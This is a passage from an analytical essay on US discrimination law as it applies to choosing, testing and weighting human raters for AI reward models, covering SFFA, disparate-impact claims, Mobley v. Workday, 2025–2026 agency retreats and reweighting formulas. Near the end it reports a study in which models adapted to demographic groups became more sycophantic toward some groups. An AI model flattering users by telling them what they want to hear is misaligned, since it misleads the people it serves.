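A laboratory could do something similar when it needs a particular kind of knowledge. Suppose it is testing how a chatbot responds to patients who say doctors ignore their pain. It could invite every applicant to describe such an experience and choose the people who give the most detailed and relevant accounts. A Black woman could explain how a doctor's assumptions about race affected her treatment. A White man with a long history of misdiagnosis could also qualify, and being Black would not be enough without relevant experience.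 This should be much easier to defend than a racial quota, though it produces a panel of people with useful experience rather than a sample of the public.

Roberts also warned that universities could not use "application essays or other means" to rebuild the system the Court had just struck down, adding that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". If the laboratory's staff gave high marks only to accounts that revealed a Black author, or kept changing the scoring until 120 Black raters passed, the essay would be a disguised quota. The law is less clear when a rule mentions neither race nor racial experience. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide what evidence challengers need to contest neutral admissions policies, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*.

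### The dispute over how far the decision reaches

Legal scholars disagree about what the Court banned. Kohler-Hausmann argues in *What Did SFFA Ban?* that nobody knows precisely, because the majority condemned decisions "based on" race without defining the phrase. The phrase could cover any decision made by someone who knows the applicant's race, or only decisions for which race is among the reasons. It could also cover drawing conclusions from an applicant's race that the applicant has not confirmed, or adopting any policy partly for racial reasons.

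The laboratory's quota fails under every meaning on her list, but whether the alternatives pass depends on which meaning applies. Advertising at historically Black colleges and then accepting applicants in order would be suspect only under the fourth. Asking raters their race after accepting them would be safe under the first, but showing their answers to the people who choose raters would not.

Three years before *SFFA*, Ho and Xiang warned that equal protection law threatened efforts to make AI systems fairer. One common technique gives each racial group its own credit-score cutoff for loans, which resembles the points awarded for race in *Gratz*. The university cases required flexible judgment about individuals, with no fixed weight for race. A model can't meet that requirement because it can only use race numerically. Ho and Xiang worried that developers would respond by not looking for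 bias at all.

They recommended relying instead on cases about government contracts, which had allowed explicit racial adjustments when a public body had strong evidence of its own part in discrimination. The size of the remedy had to match the evidence. For example, if a university found that favouring the children of alumni had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it might be able to justify adding 20 points back. For the rater panel, this approach would address only part of the shortage. If the vendor's faulty test had wrongly rejected 30 Black applicants, that might support a remedy for those 30, but not for the other 50 missing raters, who may never have heard of the work.

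Ho and Xiang also mention *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven. The company that designed the exams had deliberately consulted a disproportionate number of minority firefighters when it analysed the job, and the Court found no fault with this. It's the closest Supreme Court analogy to a balanced rater pool, because the company wanted people's judgments to build a fairer test. But nobody had challenged that step, and the firefighters it consulted already had their jobs, so the Court's silence is weak support for a company that turns applicants away from paid work to balance its rater pool.

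In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) read *SFFA* more narrowly. They want lenders, landlords and employers to look for models that predict equally well but have less unequal effects. They argue that the decision doesn't prevent this, because equal protection does not directly bind private companies and the Court was concerned with racial classifications in decisions about individuals. A developer who compares two finished models and picks the less unequal one has not decided any applicant's case by race. Black and colleagues accept that some other techniques, such as training a model to select every group at the same rate, may raise legal concerns.

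Their argument is sound within its scope, but it does not justify a rater quota. When the vendor tells the White applicant that the remaining places are for Black raters, it makes a decision about an individual because of her race. The argument is more useful later, when the laboratory has several reward models and wants to know which works best for everyone.

La Noue, who has worked as a consultant for plaintiffs in several of these cases, thinks the decision will reach far beyond universities. He lists private programmes that changed after lawsuits cited *SFFA*. The American Association of University Women dropped the racial criteria for its fellowships within seven weeks, and two large law firms opened their diversity fellowships to students of any race. Southwest Airlines stopped giving Hispanic students free flights in exchange for the use of their names and images.

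These cases are good evidence of how organisations respond to being sued, but most ended without a ruling on the merits, and they don't show that *SFFA* changed the law for private companies. Perkins Coie, one of the two law firms, told its staff in a memo that the plaintiff quoted in its complaint that employment decisions made openly on protected grounds "ran afoul of the law before and after" the ruling. A laboratory with a racial quota for freelancers was already at risk under Section 1981 in 2022, the year before *SFFA*.

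### Public contracts and employment through 2026

The contracting cases that Ho and Xiang relied on have become harder to use. In July 2026 a federal judge in Texas, David Hittner, permanently barred Houston from enforcing the racial parts of its contracting programme, which the owners of two landscaping companies had challenged in 2023. Houston argued that *SFFA* applied only to higher education. Hittner disagreed, noting that the Supreme Court had used the same framework in a voting rights case that April, as Raymond reports.

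A rater panel would have difficulty meeting the standard Hittner applied. JURIST's *US federal judge strikes down Houston's race-based contracting program* (2026) reports that he found Houston had not identified any specific past discrimination that broke the law. Evidence of general discrimination in an industry or region is not enough, according to the National Law Review. A public university could therefore hardly justify reserving places on a panel by pointing to the shortage of Black workers across the technology industry. But this is one trial judge's ruling, and he wrote that the case "addresses an unresolved issue of constitutional law", the radio station KWBU (2026) reported.

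Another federal court held in November that racial and sex preferences in farm programmes were unconstitutional, even though Congress had written them into law. The case is weaker evidence of how a judge would treat a fully contested programme, because the Justice Department and the Department of Agriculture had already agreed that the preferences were unconstitutional. *Court Declares USDA's 'Socially Disadvantaged' Farmer Preferences Unconstitutional* (Coleman, 2026) reports the ruling for a website that campaigns against such preferences.

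In employment, the main developments have been lawsuits by the federal government. In January 2026 the Justice Department sued Minnesota under Title VII over its affirmative action rules for state hiring, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (February 2, 2026)*. In September it asked for permission to amend its complaint, which Raw Story's *Trump DOJ retreats by walking back affirmative action hiring lawsuit* (2026) describes as a retreat. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (May 6, 2026)* reports that the EEOC sued the *New York Times* in May, alleging that the newspaper's goals for racial and female representation had influenced a promotion.

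The allegation against the *Times* is more relevant to a private laboratory. A company might set a goal of 12 percent for its rater panel and tell recruiters to treat it as an aspiration rather than a quota. If the recruiters then pass over a qualified White applicant to get closer to the goal, she can use the goal as evidence that race affected their decision. The EEOC still has to prove that this happened at the *Times*, but it can make the argument under Title VII without relying on *SFFA*.

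## Neutral rater tests and models that produce unequal outcomes

A vendor that never looks at anyone's race can still break the law if its entry test excludes one group far more often than another and isn't related closely enough to the work. The risk is modest for most rating projects, because freelancers can't bring this kind of claim under Section 1981 and federal agencies have largely stopped bringing it. Employees and job applicants can still bring it, including applicants rejected because of a finished model's output.

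### From *Griggs* to the 1991 Act

Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs*, had confined Black workers at a North Carolina plant to the lowest-paid department. When it opened the other departments to them in 1965, it required a high school diploma to transfer and soon accepted passing scores on two general aptitude tests instead. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees hired before the rule were doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

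A unanimous Supreme Court held in 1971 that the requirements were unlawful whatever the company's motive, and called such practices "built-in headwinds". Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, quotes the phrase in defending the theory in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026).

In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win by requiring workers to prove that the employer had no good reason for its practice. Congress reversed that rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A claim now has three stages.

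1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and proves that it causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer has to prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparity.

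Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule excludes more women than men, so the employer must show that the job requires it. Burrows describes a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it couldn't show was related to driving, even though many of them had already done the work successfully. The EEOC obtained a settlement for them in 2021.

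### A test with unequal pass rates

Suppose a vendor hires its raters as employees and tests 700 applicants. In group A, 300 of 500 applicants (60 percent) pass, compared with 90 of 200 (45 percent) in group B. Group B makes up 29 percent of the applicants but only 23 percent of those who pass.

The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the selection guidelines that the EEOC and other agencies issued in 1978. It divides the lower pass rate by the higher one. Here 45 divided by 60 is 0.75, and agencies have generally treated anything below 0.8 as evidence of a disparity. The rule is a rough guide, and a court can find a disparity when the ratio is above 0.8 or find none when it is below.

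Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Across both groups, 390 of 700 people passed, or 55.7 percent. If everyone had the same chance of passing, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be:

√(0.557 × 0.443 × (1/500 + 1/200)) = 0.0416

The actual difference is 0.15, or about 3.6 standard deviations. In 1977 the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations is hard to explain by chance, so this difference would probably get the applicant past the first stage.

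The two checks can give different results. With six more passes in group B, the ratio would be exactly 0.8, but the gap would still be 2.9 standard errors. If the vendor had tested a tenth as many people, with 30 of 50 passing in one group and 9 of 20 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A platform that tested 50,000 people in group A and 20,000 in group B could have pass rates of 60 and 58 percent. The ratio would be 0.97, and few people would think the difference mattered, but the gap would be nearly five standard errors.

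None of this shows whether the test identifies good raters. At the second stage, the vendor would need evidence from outside the test that people with higher scores rate better. It might have experts check a sample of each new rater's work. At the third stage, an applicant might point to a paid trial task that predicts accuracy equally well, with pass rates of 60 percent for group A and 55 percent for group B.

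The vendor can't defend a bad test by pointing to a balanced final panel. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency promoted Black candidates at a higher overall rate than White ones, but the Supreme Court let Black employees sue over the written test that eliminated them at the start. Advertising more widely in group B may therefore balance the panel without protecting the vendor from lawsuits by people who failed the test.

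### Three common filters

Requiring raters to have good English can exclude people by national origin. The requirement is easy to defend if raters judge whether an answer reads naturally in English, but harder if they mostly compare pictures. The level of English required also has to fit the work. A vendor that marks applicants down for their accents in a telephone interview would struggle to explain why accent matters in a job that involves only reading and clicking.

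Vendors often test applicants on how well they agree with labels that the developer's researchers have already assigned, which works badly if those labels are wrong. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, cites a study of hate speech datasets in which annotators disproportionately labelled posts in Black vernacular English as offensive. Models trained on those labels then flagged such posts too often.

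Suppose a test has 20 items and a pass mark of 16, and five of the items are harmless posts in this dialect that the researchers labelled offensive. An applicant who judges all 20 correctly scores 15 and fails. Another applicant who misreads those five posts as the researchers did, and makes three mistakes on the other items, scores 17 and passes. If Black applicants are more likely to understand the dialect, the test will exclude more of them for judging those posts correctly.

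Even a test with no such errors may be unrelated to the job. Agreement with the developer is a fair qualification in Coyne's extension role, where raters apply the developer's standards. But if the developer wants to learn what the public thinks, agreement with its researchers is unrelated to the job, and screening for it removes some of the opinions the developer is paying to collect.

**Removing raters who often disagree.** Suppose a platform drops anyone who disagrees with the majority on more than 15 percent of items. Members of the largest group disagree on 10 percent. Members of a smaller group disagree on 60 percent of the items about their own group, which make up a fifth of the total, and on 10 percent of the rest. Their overall rate is 20 percent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60), so the platform would drop a typical member. Differences this large are probably rare, because demographic traits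 only weakly predict individual ratings, and an applicant would have to prove the disparity using the platform's own data.

The platform presumably wants to catch people who click at random. It could show each rater a few items twice, some days apart, and remove those who keep contradicting themselves. This would catch careless raters without removing people who consistently hold a minority view. If this test worked as well as the old filter, a platform that refused to use it would be in a weak position at the third stage.

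### Which raters can bring a claim

These examples assume that the raters are employees or job applicants. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that Section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, so a freelancer who fails the same test has no disparate-impact claim under that statute. With racial quotas, by contrast, using freelancers can leave a vendor worse off.

Employees aged 40 or over can bring impact claims under the federal age statute, but their employer has an easier defence because it only needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago have held that rejected outside applicants can't bring these claims.

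An impact claim under Title VII also involves less money than a case about a quota, because a winning plaintiff can get lost pay and a court order but not compensatory or punitive damages. If group B had passed at group A's rate, 30 more of its members would have passed. At $2,000 of work each, their lost pay comes to $60,000.

British law protects freelancers more, because the Equality Act's rules on indirect discrimination also cover many of them. A London vendor would have to show that its test was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, even if none of its raters were employees.

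### Unequal results from the finished model

A narrow group of raters can also affect people who never applied to be raters. Suppose an employer uses the laboratory's chatbot to rank job applications, and the chatbot recommends 40 percent of White applicants for interviews but 30 percent of Black applicants. A rejected Black applicant can sue the employer without knowing who the raters were, because she is challenging the employer's use of the rankings.

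The employer then has to prove that the rankings are related to the job. The reward model's scores don't prove this, because a high score means only that raters would probably have liked the chatbot's answer. The employer needs evidence of how the people it hired have performed. The raters may become relevant at the third stage, if the applicant can show that a version of the model trained on better ratings would rank people equally well with less disparity. Whether a company must look for such a model itself is a separate dispute.

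A user who gets worse career advice from the same chatbot has no claim under Title VII, because the developer neither employs her nor screens her for an employer. Whether Title VII applies depends on how people use the model, and the developer of a general chatbot may not know all its uses.

Similar cases have arisen in lending and housing. In 2025 the lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its model was more likely to deny loans to Black and Hispanic applicants. According to the Leadership Conference, the state faulted Earnest partly for training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The same complaint could apply to carelessly collected preference data, though a settlement sets no precedent.

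In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, software that scored prospective tenants did not count their housing vouchers, which cover about 73 percent of the rent. A tenant with a voucher would pay about $540 a month for a $2,000 flat, but the software compared her income with the full rent. Voucher holders are disproportionately Black and Hispanic. A federal judge rejected SafeRent's argument that it only supplied scores and left decisions to landlords, and the company later settled for almost $2.3 million.

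### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading employment case against an AI vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. One rejection came within an hour, and another came from a company where he was already doing the same job as a contractor.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims over race, age and disability proceed, although Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday was its clients' agent, which would make it an "employer" under the relevant statutes. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged enough to suggest intent.

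In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had objected that these applicants had different qualifications and that employers gave its recommendations different weight. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin found common evidence could settle whether the system disadvantages older applicants. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) cautions that the bar at this stage is low, and employers usually ask the court to reconsider once the parties have exchanged evidence. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers (Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, 2026).

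Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running record of the case, lists three important rulings from last summer. On June 1 the court held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the applicants may have to measure the disparity themselves. On June 22 Judge Lin kept the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. On July 6 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that rejected applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. The federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago disagree with her on that point, so the question may well come up again.

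No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The agency argument also depends on employers having delegated part of their hiring to the vendor, so it fits a laboratory that sells a service for ranking candidates much better than one that sells a general chatbot some recruiters use.

### Throwing out a test after seeing the results

An employer that scraps test results because they show a disparity can also be discriminating. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, 58 percent of White candidates and 32 percent of Black candidates passed New Haven's exam for fire lieutenant. No Black candidate scored high enough on the lieutenant or captain exam for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and promoted nobody. Seventeen White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

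The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. The city had discarded the results because of the successful candidates' race, which was disparate treatment. An employer can justify this only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates were well below the four-fifths line, but that is relevant only to the first stage of a disparate-impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

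The vendor with pass rates of 60 and 45 percent is in a similar position. If it cancels the test because too few people in group B passed, the 390 people who passed could sue, and the 0.75 ratio wouldn't be a sufficient defence. It also can't keep the test and lower the pass mark for group B, because the 1991 Act forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs by race.

The vendor faces much less legal risk if it finds five items with wrong labels. It can correct the answer key and rescore all 700 applicants, since a vendor would fix wrong answers no matter who had given them. The Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. A small pilot therefore helps the vendor remove bad items before anyone has a result to lose.

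*Ricci* probably offers no excuse to a vendor that uses only freelancers, since it has no impact liability under Section 1981 to avoid.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to eliminate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* lists the departments of Justice, Education, Labor and the Treasury among those that have since abandoned it. The main changes affecting AI developers and their customers are these:

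| Agency | Action | Law that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Issued opinions in June 2026 against the EEOC's guidelines and against impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The statutes, as courts interpret them |
| CFPB | Removed the "effects test" from its lending rules, effective July 2026 | State lending law |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Proposed in January 2026 to remove its impact rules | A 2015 Supreme Court decision allowing impact claims under the Fair Housing Act |
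| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Announced on August 7, 2026 that it would bring no more impact claims | Intentional discrimination claims against lenders |
| EEOC | Began withdrawing its selection guidelines | Title VII |

The EEOC's plan affects rater tests most directly. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency projected in its agenda that it would withdraw the main part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective the following January. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

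The withdrawal could hurt some employers. Besides the four-fifths rule, the guidelines contain a standard method for proving that a test is related to the job. Without them, a vendor would still have to prove this but would have no official method to follow. Courts may keep using the method because it reflects decades of research on testing.

Vendors that check raters' backgrounds have also lost some guidance. On October 28 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 document on criminal records, which had warned that blanket exclusions could have an unlawful impact by race. The statute hasn't changed, so such claims are still possible.

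### The FTC's case and its critics

The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* makes an argument about particular statutes and a broader objection to disparate-impact theory. The statutory argument starts from the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision, which held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's motives. The Fair Housing Act meets this test because it forbids landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The FTC finds no similar wording in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The FTC also enforces a general ban on unfair business practices, which doesn't mention discrimination or name any protected group.

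Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said in 2024 that every district and appellate court to consider the question had accepted impact claims under the lending statute. The FTC now replies that no appellate court has held this and that no court has applied the 2015 test to the statute. The test is a problem for lending claims, but it doesn't help employers, because Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The FTC itself cites those words as an example of language supporting impact claims.

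The broader objection, which the Office of Legal Counsel also raises, is that fear of liability pushes businesses into balancing their results by race. The FTC adds that almost any policy affects groups differently, often for innocent reasons, and that judges are already good at detecting hidden intent. It quotes Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, where he wrote that Title VII's disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". The Justice Department would limit disparate-impact theory by giving employers more room to explain their practices, requiring stricter proof of causation, and requiring that alternatives work "just as well".

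Burrows, replying to the Justice Department, says the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects workers of every race equally. An employer with a job-related test doesn't have to balance the results across groups. The FTC considers it unsettled whether White people can bring racial disparate-impact claims, and argues that a legal theory available only to some groups would be unconstitutional.

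The Leadership Conference adds that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the recommendation, because even its developers may not know how it works. *Mobley* supports this point, since the intent claim failed at the outset while the impact claims have survived for more than two years. The FTC would presumably answer that if nobody intended to discriminate, there was no discrimination. The two sides ultimately disagree about whether an unnecessary barrier is wrong in itself or matters only as evidence of a bad motive.

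The FTC's worry about balancing is most convincing for a small firm that can't afford to validate its test and finds it cheaper to even out results across groups. A vendor with a faulty answer key can correct the key instead, and ending disparate-impact liability would remove one of its reasons to look for errors.

### Claims that remain

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. A rejected applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC but can still sue if the agency does nothing. The Supreme Court could narrow these claims, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the Court's pending school admissions case may affect employment law.

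American Banker reports that California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate-impact liability into their statutes. State laws vary in their coverage of freelancers, so a national vendor can't assume that the federal limit on freelancers' claims applies everywhere.

Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep their validation records even if the EEOC stops requiring them, mainly because of the burden of proof. If an applicant proves a disparity and the vendor has deleted the evidence that its test predicted good ratings, the vendor could lose even if the test was sound.

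## Weighting and conditioning on group membership in training

A laboratory that can't safely choose raters by race may still have a record of their race after they finish. It can then give some groups' judgments more weight, predict each group's preferences separately, or build a chatbot that answers differently depending on the user's group. Weighting carries much less legal risk than a quota because no rater loses paid work. The risk is greatest when a model uses the group of the person it is answering or judging, especially if that person is seeking a job, a loan or a home. No court appears to have ruled on any of these methods for preference data.

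### Weighting the preference loss

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

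Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which is the average penalty for predicting those choices badly:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, if the reward model scores answer 1 one point above answer 2, each rater who chose answer 1 adds 0.31 to the total loss and each rater who chose answer 2 adds 1.31. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that this formula assumes all raters share the same preferences. When they don't, the learned scores depend on who is in the rater pool.

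A laboratory can adjust for this by multiplying each rater's penalty by a weight:

weighted loss = −Σ wᵢ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ = target share of rater i's group ÷ its share of the pool

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare the same two answers. Group A has 800 raters and group B has 200, but the laboratory wants the groups to count equally. It gives each A rater a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and each B rater a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. If 60 percent of A (480 raters) and 30 percent of B (60 raters) prefer answer 1, its unweighted support is 54 percent. Its weighted support is (480 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 45 percent, so the reward model learns to score answer 2 higher.

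The weights also make the estimate less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The margin of error rises from about 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Each B rater now counts as much as four A raters, so a few careless raters in group B can distort the result four times as much as the same number in group A. Weighting also adds no information about group B, because the laboratory still has ratings from only 200 of its members.

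The loss in effective sample size is smaller for the laboratory that is short of Black raters. If it counts each of its 40 Black raters three times, its effective sample size is about 857, whereas keeping strictly to its quota would limit the panel to 333 raters.

Weighting may not improve the finished model much, though. Sana and colleagues trained versions of Llama on the PRISM data and tested them on 3,000 questions. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults helped write. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0 percent of the time (confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4 percent). The model trained only on the 145-person panel beat the unweighted one 61.8 percent of the time, despite using a tenth of the data.

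This result is weaker support for hiring by quota than it seems, because the researchers drew their panel from people who had already done the work. They turned nobody away, so in law their selection is closer to giving the other raters a weight of zero than to refusing to hire them. A laboratory could do the same if it were willing to pay 1,394 people and use the judgments of only 145. The panel's advantage may also be partly luck, since the two methods have the same objective on average and the researchers trained on only one panel. They matched seven traits at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much race contributed.

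### Raters whose judgments count less

An A rater with a weight of 0.625 might object that the laboratory discounted her work because of her race. The record would support her, because the weight is based directly on the race she reported. It would be harder for her to show that the weighting made her worse off in a relationship the law covers. She got the same work and pay as a B rater, and her contract probably never promised her any influence over the model. An employee would have to show some harm to the terms or conditions of her job, as *Muldrow* requires, and a freelancer would have to show a similar loss under Section 1981.

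Her claim is weak but not hopeless. Shirley Ferrill, who made race-matched calls for the Parker Group, was also given work, and her award still included compensation for humiliation. A laboratory might face a similar complaint if it told its raters that some races' opinions would count four times as much as others'.

The claim becomes much stronger if the weights affect pay or future work. Suppose the laboratory pays a bonus of $100 multiplied by each rater's weight. An A rater gets $62.50 and a B rater gets $250 for the same task, so the laboratory is paying them differently because of race. A vendor that invited back only its highly weighted raters would be choosing workers by race. The laboratory can avoid both problems by keeping the weights from whoever handles payment and recruitment.

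A rater also has more reason to complain if the laboratory has promised the panel a real say in how the model behaves. Under Coyne's authority model, the raters are like a legislature, and weighting them by race is like giving some members four votes. That may be unfair, but the constitutional rules on equal voting power apply to governments, not private companies.

A public university that weights answers by race has to consider the Constitution. Its weights classify people by race and are applied mechanically to reach a fixed share, and the Supreme Court disfavors each of these features. But government surveys routinely weight answers by race to match the census, and a respondent loses nothing when her answer counts for less in an average. A court could reasonably treat the university's weights like survey weights if the university was only measuring opinion.

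### Predicting each group separately

A balanced panel doesn't guarantee that the model will reflect every group's views, as Coyne notes, because a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. The laboratory can instead give the model each rater's group, g, as an input:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁(g) − r₂(g))

In the example, the model would learn that answer 1 leads by 0.41 points in group A and trails by 0.85 in group B. If the chatbot has to give everyone the same answer, the laboratory still needs a single ranking. Weighting the groups by their share of the pool puts answer 1 ahead by 0.15 points, and weighting them equally puts it behind by 0.22. Conditioning therefore only postpones the choice of weights. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the central difficulty as deciding what to estimate, such as an average preference, each subgroup's preference or each individual's, and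 better statistical methods don't remove the need for that decision.

Some models multiply the gap in scores by a number, β, that estimates how reliable each rater is. A high β means the rater's choices closely follow the common scores, and a β near zero means they look random. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, researchers have also let β depend on raters' demographic traits. In the example, such a model may give group B a low β because its choices go against the common scores. The laboratory would then have a file that marks one racial group as less reliable, mainly because it is outnumbered.

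Other methods give a smaller group its own reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used a general reward model to remove a minority group's comparisons where the group's preference matched the model's prediction, then gave less weight to those that remained. The filter focuses training on how the group differs, but a developer who relied on the result might forget how much the groups have in common.

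As an alternative to weighting, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each answer with others scored under the same group's preferences. If one group's model scores two answers 8 and 9, and a harsher group's model scores them 2 and 3, both of the harsher group's scores fall below the overall average of 5.5. When each score is compared with its own group's average instead, the 9 and the 3 both count as improvements.

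None of these methods harms a rater merely by predicting what her group will prefer, but a vendor could harm her by using the prediction to check the quality of her work. Suppose it compares each rater's choices with the model's prediction for her race and drops raters who disagree too often. A Black rater could then lose her job for not answering the way the model predicts Black people will, and she would have a straightforward disparate-treatment claim.

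### Training for the worst-off group

A developer may care less about the average than about whichever group the model serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, proposed a method that minimises the largest loss of any group:

minimise the maximum of (loss of group A, loss of group B, …)

The method raises a group's weight as that group's losses accumulate, so groups whose choices the model predicts badly have more influence on training. The weights can rise or fall and don't depend on a target share.

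In a simple version of the example, the model isn't given a rater's group and can learn only one score gap between the two answers. Group B has the larger loss if the model favours answer 1, and group A does if it favours answer 2. Minimising the larger loss therefore gives the two answers equal scores, so the model favours neither. This requires giving group A two-thirds of the total weight and group B one-third.

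| Method | Group A's share of the weight | Group B's share | Support for answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 80% | 20% | 54% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Worst-off group | 67% | 33% | 50% |

Ramesh and colleagues avoid some of this deadlock by adding the group to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. In their tests on global opinion data, this significantly improved results for the worst-off groups. They acknowledge that the method can be too cautious and may reduce average performance.

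The raters' legal position is about the same as with ordinary weights, since they all keep their work and pay. The method is somewhat easier to defend because it doesn't favour any particular race. If White raters had the highest loss, the method would increase their weight. But it still sorts people by race, so a public university couldn't assume that it avoids strict scrutiny.

A developer that wants to justify the method by its benefits should also check that they are real. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined a related technique, which picks the prompt whose lowest group score is highest. On one dataset of online comments, the apparent gain was no larger than chance could explain. On a multilingual dataset, a real improvement for Amharic barely raised the lowest score because another language had become the lowest. If group B's accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent while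 group C stays at 62, the lowest score rises by only two points. None of the four gains for particular groups carried over to the other two models tested.

### Answers that depend on the user's group

A deployed chatbot could also use the user's group to shape its answers. It might learn that women in the rater pool preferred longer answers and then write longer answers for women. This is the clearest case of different treatment so far, because two people who type the same words get different answers based on a protected attribute.

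Conditioning a chatbot's answers on users' sex may bring little benefit. Suppose 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men prefer long answers, and the chatbot has equal numbers of each. Giving everyone long answers disappoints half of all users, while giving long answers to women and short ones to men disappoints 45 percent. Asking each user which length they prefer would disappoint almost nobody and wouldn't require knowing their sex.

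Conditioning can also have side effects. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested models adapted to demographic groups, either through a description in the prompt or through further training. The training used each group's most common answers to Pew Research Center surveys, so a view held by only a narrow majority became the target for the whole group. The same method brought models closer to some groups' opinions than to others'. It also changed how sycophantic the models were, or how readily they told people what they wanted to hear, even when the prompt contained no demographic information. A company trying to serve every group better could therefore end up with a product that flatters some groups more than others.

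Whether a user has a claim depends on how she is using the chatbot. Suppose it advises a woman to ask for a salary of $90,000 and a man with the same experience to ask for $100,000. She could lose $10,000 a year by following the advice, but neither Title VII nor Section 1981 is likely to help her. In California, she could sue under the state's Unruh Act, which requires businesses to give people equal services regardless of sex, race, religion and several other traits.

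A Black subscriber who got the lower figure because of his race would have a better federal claim, since Section 1981 covers race and he has a contract with the developer. The developer might argue that it promised him only a chatbot, but he could answer that White subscribers got a better one for the same price.

The law is much stricter in lending, housing and hiring. If a bank's chatbot steers Black customers towards a 7 percent loan and White customers with the same finances towards a 6 percent loan, the bank is treating credit applicants differently because of race. Evidence that Black raters preferred the explanation of the 7 percent loan wouldn't help the bank. Property sites have a similar problem if their chatbots suggest different neighbourhoods to Black and White buyers.

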